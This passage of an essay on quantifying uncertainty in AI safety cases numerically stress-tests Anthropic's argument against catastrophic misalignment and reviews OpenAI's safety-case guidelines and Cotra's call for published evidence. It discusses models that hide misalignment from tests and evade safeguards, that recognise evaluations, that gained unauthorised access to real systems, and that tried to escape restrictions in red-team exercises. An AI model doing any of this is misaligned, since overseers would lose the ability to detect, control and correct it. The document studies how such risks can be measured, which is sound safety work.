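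It is hard to know how likely the argument is to be wrong. Strigini (2023) advises analysts to learn from history how much to doubt each kind of claim about each kind of system. Frontier AI has little such history, so a figure like 90% would be a guess.

### Belief and Plausibility

If nobody can give a meaningful probability, an analyst can describe the evidence instead. Lohn explains how with the example of a person who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One of those sides has a star and the other two are blank. The person wants to know whether the next roll will show a star.

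- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side certainly has one, so Belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides certainly have none, so Plausibility is 4/6.

The difference of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility represents the unknown sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer wouldn't show how much they don't know. Seeing more sides narrows the difference, and once all six are visible, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability.

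The same measures apply to Lohn's division of an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. If the expert is not fully reliable, the analyst can scale down both certainties and assign the remainder to ignorance. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that none will happen, but the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. Multiplying both certainties by 0.3 gives 6% and 24%, which leaves 70% ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe falls from 20% to 6%, while its Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%.

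A report must therefore give both Belief and Plausibility. An untested model has a Belief in catastrophe of 0, which sounds reassuring, but a Plausibility of 1. For a release decision, it is safer to require strong evidence that the risk is acceptable than to approve the model because the evidence of unacceptable risk is weak.

Conflicting experts are harder to handle. Lohn imagines two witnesses, one 80% reliable and one 75% reliable, who confidently accuse different people of the same murder. They cannot both be right, so the evidence against the first witness's suspect is the chance that only the first witness is reliable, 80% × 25% = 20%. A common next step is to discard the 60% chance that both are reliable, since that is impossible, and rescale the rest. Belief in that suspect's guilt then becomes 50%.

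Rescaling can produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the filter caused a failure and 1% certain that the monitor did, while another is 99% certain that the network caused it and 1% certain that the monitor did. They agree only on the monitor, so rescaling gives it a Belief of 100%, although both considered it very unlikely. Lohn notes that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility also may not bound a probability.

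### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how confident a developer could be in one. They used an existing argument that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot help attackers much. The argument's claims include that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks more effective and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

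They took a small fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They got this result from two methods:

- Multiplying the confidences, which assumes independence: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952
- Adding the doubts, which gives a lower limit however the components depend on one another: 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

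Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, particularly for claims about the future. A full safety case also has many more components. If it had 100, a developer who added up the doubts about each would need 99.95% confidence in every one. Making several different arguments for the same claim could help. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have only a 1% chance of both being wrong, although a shared mistake could remove most of that benefit.

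Even 95% confidence may be far too low, as Strigini's calculation shows. If the conclusion has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the failure probability is 1% when it is wrong, this alone adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure probability. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that scaling up everyday techniques does not make them rigorous enough.

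The confidence figures also need a source. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as experts estimating probabilities over several rounds. This process is easier to repeat and inspect than a discussion among people, but the models may make the same mistake each time. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers at all, though they think trying can improve a safety case by exposing doubts. They recommend that people outside the company look for flaws.

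### Inputs and omissions

Each method replaces the missing error bound with some other judgement.

| Method | What the analyst must supply | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Info-gap robustness | An estimate, a way to scale errors and a tolerated level | A wide margin around a bad guess can look safe |
| Counting scenarios | The full range of possibilities and a weight for each | Equal weights act as hidden probabilities |
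| Chance that the argument is wrong | Confidence in the argument and the failure rate if it is wrong | A confidence such as 90% may be a guess |
| Belief and Plausibility | Evidence for and against, and how reliable it is | Low Belief in harm may only mean that nobody has looked |
| Confidence in a safety case | Every claim in the argument and confidence in each | Missing claims make the total too high |

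An analyst can use more than one of these methods. For the three barriers, allowing for estimates that are too low by a factor of 1.5 raises the joint failure probability to about 0.0004 if the barriers fail independently, or to 0.075 if they always fail together. Allowing for larger errors in the estimates lowers the acceptable chance that the argument for independence is wrong, in this case from 1.8% when the estimates are exact to about 0.8%.

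Harms that nobody has imagined are the hardest to include in an estimate. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they cannot describe. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while a separate group of insurance specialists estimates how likely and how costly each one is. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

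Repeating this process should reveal some harms that nobody had imagined, so that analysts can at least try to estimate their probability. Carpenter and colleagues add that detail can reduce exaggerated fears, because a full story shows how many things must go wrong before the disaster happens. They do not claim that the list will be complete, so a developer who adds up the scenarios' probabilities still needs to allow for what the writers missed.

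## A worked test of a developer's published risk argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic states most of its conclusions in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so an outsider has to replace those words with numbers to find out how much error the argument can withstand. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions used to test one numerical reading of the argument. They are not Anthropic's own calculation or an independent estimate of the risk.

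The August report appears to be the latest. It followed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, and Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, so the next may appear by February 2027. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was still working on the August edition in the autumn. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, its reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they were reviewing a different section from the one on misalignment.

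### Anthropic's eight claims

The argument is about the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic considers two models as they stood on 15 July 2026, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Model 2 is slightly more capable, and Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

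Anthropic separates misalignment it has observed from misalignment it may have missed. Undetected misalignment could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour in most situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some. For each kind, the risk depends on whether the misalignment exists, whether it would lead to catastrophic harm if nothing intervened, and whether anything does intervene.

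| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Would it cause catastrophic harm? | Would something prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, in some forms | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Part of Claim 4 | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

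Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has looked for severe pervasive misalignment and found none, but that is reassuring only if the search would probably have detected a misaligned model. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to happen. Claim 8 is that there is little risk that someone will deliberately build misalignment into a model.

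Anthropic has raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as adding that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

Anthropic also lists four reasons why the assessment might be too optimistic. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or recognise tests more often. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. And some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and do more harm, than Anthropic expects.

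### Putting numbers on the words

People disagree widely about what such phrases mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Official scales for phrases like "very unlikely" help only a little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10%, while US intelligence agencies define it as 5–20%. When David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the climate panel's reports, they tended to interpret the probability phrases as less extreme than the panel intended.

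The test below uses the following ranges. Any definition that Anthropic gives for a term takes precedence over them.

| Phrase | Range | Working value |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 5% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 20% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 33–50% | 40% |
| Somewhat likely | 50–67% | 60% |

Even with an agreed value for each phrase, combining the phrases takes some care. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment and its examination of how it trained the current models each suggest that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

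Multiplying 20%, 20%, 40% and 40% would be a mistake, because all four figures are probabilities of the same thing. If each one came from independent evidence and started from even odds, the correct method would be to multiply the odds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.028, or a probability of about 2.7%

But several of these lines depend on a misaligned model revealing its misalignment. If all four were the same evidence in different forms, the combined probability would be no lower than about 20%. The working value of 5% therefore assumes the four lines overlap somewhat, but not much.

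### One path to harm

Unknown pervasive misalignment is the most useful path to test, because Anthropic relies mainly on its being very unlikely and is less confident of stopping the harm if it does exist. The unit of exposure here is one model over its whole period of use inside Anthropic. The path has three steps:

- m, the probability that the model has severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected: 5%
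- a, the probability that a model with such misalignment acts in a way that would cause a catastrophe if nothing intervened: 10%
- u, the probability that no safeguard prevents the catastrophe once the model has acted in that way: 40%

The 40% follows from reading "somewhat likely" as 60%. The 10% is a guess, since none of Anthropic's eight main claims rates this step. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so one can multiply them without assuming independence:

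m × a × u = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The ambiguity of the two phrases alone could lead two readers who accept everything Anthropic wrote to risks that differ by a factor of 15. With *a* fixed at 10%, the most favourable ends of both ranges give a risk of 0.03%, and the least favourable ends give 0.5%.

The unrated step matters more still. If a careful reader refused to guess and set a to 100%, the result would be 2%.

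The test uses tolerated levels of 1% and 0.5% per model. These are very lenient for a catastrophe, and far looser than the oil industry's limit for a single death. At a tolerated level of 0.1%, the path would fail even if the estimates were exactly right, so there would be no robustness to calculate.

Because the estimates include both rare and fairly likely events, it is better to measure errors in odds. If the true odds are k times the estimated odds, an estimate e becomes:

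p = k × e / (1 − e + k × e)

The table shows the worst case when every estimate's odds may be too low by a factor of 1.5, and when they may be too low by a factor of 3. The factor of 1.5 is about the median error in OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT.

| | Estimate | Odds 1.5 times as high | Odds 3 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment exists (m) | 5% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| Model acts on it (a) | 10% | 14.3% | 25% |
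| Safeguards fail (u) | 40% | 50% | 66.7% |
| All three | 0.20% | 0.52% | 2.3% |

The risk rises with every input, so the worst case is the upper corner of the box. To find the robustness, put the formula for p into all three steps, which gives:

worst case = 2k³ / [(19 + k) × (9 + k) × (3 + 2k)]

This equals 0.01 when k ≈ 2.01 and 0.005 when k ≈ 1.47. The robustness, expressed as a horizon of uncertainty h = ln k, is 0.70 at the 1% level and 0.39 at the 0.5% level. The conclusion therefore withstands a typical forecasting error at the 1% level but just fails to at the 0.5% level.

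When the path reaches 0.5%, m is 7.2% and safeguards still succeed slightly more than half the time. Those values are within the ranges for "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so Anthropic could be right in both verbal judgements even if the risk exceeded the tolerated level.

If the odds may be three times as high as estimated, confirming one estimate would lower the worst case from 2.3% to:

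- 0.8%, if the developer confirms m
- 0.9%, if the developer confirms a
- 1.4%, if the developer confirms u

Better evidence about the safeguards alone would not bring the worst case below 1%, partly because their estimated failure probability is already high and so has less room to rise. Improving the safeguards themselves would still lower the risk in proportion.

### If the model can hide

The calculation so far applies the same 40% to all misaligned models. But a model with strong covert capabilities could use them both to conceal its misalignment from Anthropic's tests and to evade the safeguards meant to catch it later.

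Claim 1 is that such capabilities are "unlikely", which the scale above puts at 20%. Suppose that when a model has them, safeguards always fail. Suppose too that the chance of undetected misalignment is then 20% instead of 5%, because much of the evidence for Claim 3 no longer counts. The chance that the model acts stays at 10%. The total is:

0.8 × (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.0016 + 0.004 = 0.0056

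The risk is now 0.56%, almost three times the earlier figure, and exceeds the stricter tolerated level even if every estimate is correct. The 0.4% from models that can hide corresponds to the shared-cause probability γ in the earlier section on joint failures. If Anthropic made its safeguards perfect against every other kind of model, the total would still be 0.4%.

Errors also have more effect. If the odds of all five inputs may be 1.5 times as high as estimated, the chance of covert capabilities rises to 27.3%, as does the chance of misalignment given those capabilities. The worst case is:

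0.727 × 0.0052 + 0.273 × 0.273 × 0.143 = 0.0038 + 0.0106 = 0.0144

If the odds are three times as high, the worst case is 5.9%. The largest factor at which the conclusion still holds at the 1% level falls from 2.01 to about 1.28.

This version is sensitive to a different guess, that safeguards always fail against a model with covert capabilities. Protections that limit what a model can reach might still work, whatever the model intends. If they prevented half of the catastrophes, the total would be 0.36%, and the path would pass at both tolerated levels, taking the estimates as given.

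### If models recognise the tests

Suppose the model has no special ability to hide, and the steps are the same as in the original calculation, but Anthropic has misread its evidence. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how one mistake could have two effects. If models recognise tests more consistently than Anthropic believes, its behavioural tests are weaker evidence of alignment. If they also understand their oversight better than it believes, it has less reason to be confident that they cannot exploit gaps in monitoring.

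Such a mistake would make the estimates for m and u too low at the same time. It would not affect a, which was only a guess. If the true odds of both m and u are twice the estimated odds, then:

0.095 × 0.1 × 0.571 = 0.0054

If there are no other errors, the factor for this shared mistake can be as large as 3.25 before the path's probability exceeds 1%, or 1.88 before it exceeds 0.5%. If the shared factor is 2, all three estimates can each be wrong by a further factor of only about 1.32 before the probability exceeds 1%.

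| Version | Estimated risk | Worst case, further factor of 1.5 | Worst case, further factor of 3 | Largest factor at 1% | Largest factor at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 0.20% | 0.52% | 2.3% | 2.01 | 1.47 |
| Shared cause | 0.56% | 1.4% | 5.9% | 1.28 | None |
| Shared mistake (factor of 2) | 0.54% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 1.32 | None |

The shared cause and the shared mistake give almost the same results but need different remedies. More realistic tests would help correct the shared mistake. They would help less with the shared cause, a model that can hide its misalignment, because the model could hide it in realistic tests too. For that, a developer would need safeguards that work without detecting the model's intentions.

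The other limitations Anthropic lists affect the test differently. A sudden change with scale would make the error bounds too narrow for the next model. Dangerous context-dependent misalignment belongs to another path, so the developer would have to add its probability to this path's. Claim 7 also applies, because no error bound covers a path that Anthropic has not thought of, and even a 1% chance that the whole argument is wrong could outweigh the 0.2% estimate.

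### Are words better than invented numbers?

The calculation above is a fair argument for verbal ratings. It depends heavily on a 10% estimate that has no evidence behind it, yet a reader who sees "0.2%" may suppose that somebody measured it. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes this objection to forecasts of human extinction, because no tested method lies behind them. The essay does not reject numerical forecasting in general, but its objection applies equally well to a developer's guess about undetected misalignment.

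Verbal ratings also let reviewers agree on a conclusion without settling every step. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several subclaims weak. METR added that it would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use with no major incidents. A developer that had to defend an exact figure might publish less, and the verbal reports do disclose a lot. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them for revealing alarming information Anthropic could have withheld.

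A rating can stay the same when the risk changes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rates the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. Readers therefore know that the risk rose, but not by how much.

The opposite happened in August, when the rating changed although Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old one. The Next Web interprets the change as an allowance for uncertainty. That is a sensible reason to be more cautious, but the one-word rating now combines the estimated risk with the possible error in it. If Anthropic gave an estimate and a separate error bound, readers could see which had changed.

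Words can also make a serious risk sound acceptable. A 10% chance counts as "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. Yet when experts in a survey judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, called the result "incredibly worrisome". He said the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, and that the researchers warned against adding the 24 probabilities together because the categories overlap.

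A developer can use both words and numbers. It can measure how often its monitors miss known misbehaviour, so it has little excuse for describing that rate only in words. A wide range with reasons is a more honest estimate of the chance of undetected misalignment than a single figure. Even a range of 1% to 10% would have removed much of the guesswork from the test above.

### What a developer would have to publish

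To run this test without inventing its inputs, an outsider would need five things from the developer.

For this path, the developer would have to specify the unit of exposure its rating covers, such as one task, one year or the whole life of a model. The choice can change a rate greatly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents of unauthorised access, found in a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds turned up no others as severe. Three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million.

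The developer should give a separate estimate for every step, including the one that the test had to fill with a guess, and state which earlier steps each estimate assumes. For example, "somewhat likely to prevent harm" means something different for an ordinary misaligned model than for one that can hide from its monitors.

To judge the evidence behind each estimate, outsiders need to know the number of trials and failures, how the developer graded the trials, which sources several estimates share, and what the developer left out. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts with internet access, which the company discovered while collecting material for METR. A low miss rate on the transcripts it did search would not have revealed the omission.

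**Data on joint failures.** The developer could create models with known misalignment, put them through its usual tests and monitoring, and publish how often both missed the problem. It could publish only totals, without describing how the models evaded detection, so that the data would be of little use to an attacker.

The developer should set the **tolerated level** of failure probability before seeing the results, and set it for all paths together. If ten paths like this one share a limit of 1%, each is allowed only about 0.1%, and the estimates for this path already exceed that.

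Access for a few reviewers is not a full substitute. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the underlying data in the way later agreements with Anthropic should allow. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

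### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI took a different approach in guidelines published on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, companies would have to prepare a safety case before such training begins. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the training. The managers in charge of the training would be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

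The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards: containment, monitoring and training for aligned behaviour. Some recommendations would produce inputs for a numerical test. OpenAI wants monitors that miss few misaligned actions, which a developer can check only by estimating a miss rate. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which training must stop. Such a threshold resembles a tolerated level, but it limits one warning sign instead of the overall risk.

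The vetoes give a company several chances to stop a dangerous run, but the managers all read the same safety case, so a mistake in it could mislead them all. A reviewer with separate evidence would add more protection than another manager reading the same document.

The guidelines differ from the five requirements mainly in who sees the evidence, since their reviewers work inside the company. The guidelines also do not cover a model's use after training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, so a safety case for a training run can't replace one for deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

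By November, OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, the company assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their restrictions, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These exercises test several layers of protection at once, so publishing the number of attempts and successes could give outsiders the data they need on joint failures.

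Outsiders should be able to reproduce the figures a developer publishes. OpenAI later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It suggested basing those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and released figures for its own models. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

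### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks much of the discussion about verifying safety claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She thinks evidence is most lacking and wants companies to publish far more of it. She also wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and look for ways to test them, instead of only checking a company's structured argument.

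She gives three reasons for making the evidence public. Companies could learn about their competitors' practices in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. And everyone could judge how well the evaluators had done their job, which would make it hard for companies to get away with hiring lenient ones.

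Cotra's argument is partly an objection to the five requirements above. A developer could meet the requirement for separate estimates by guessing a number for every step, and the result would look testable even though it was based on guesses. If a developer can publish only one of the five at first, Cotra's reasoning suggests it should be the evidence. Outsiders could use good data to make their own estimates, but estimates published without data would be no more useful to them than the verbal ratings.

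Evidence alone wouldn't settle whether a model is safe enough, because no experiment can determine how much risk people should accept. Some of the evidence will also stay private. Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some information to protect their intellectual property, and that evaluators have limited time. METR's own report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test has an appendix on methods but omits the prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.
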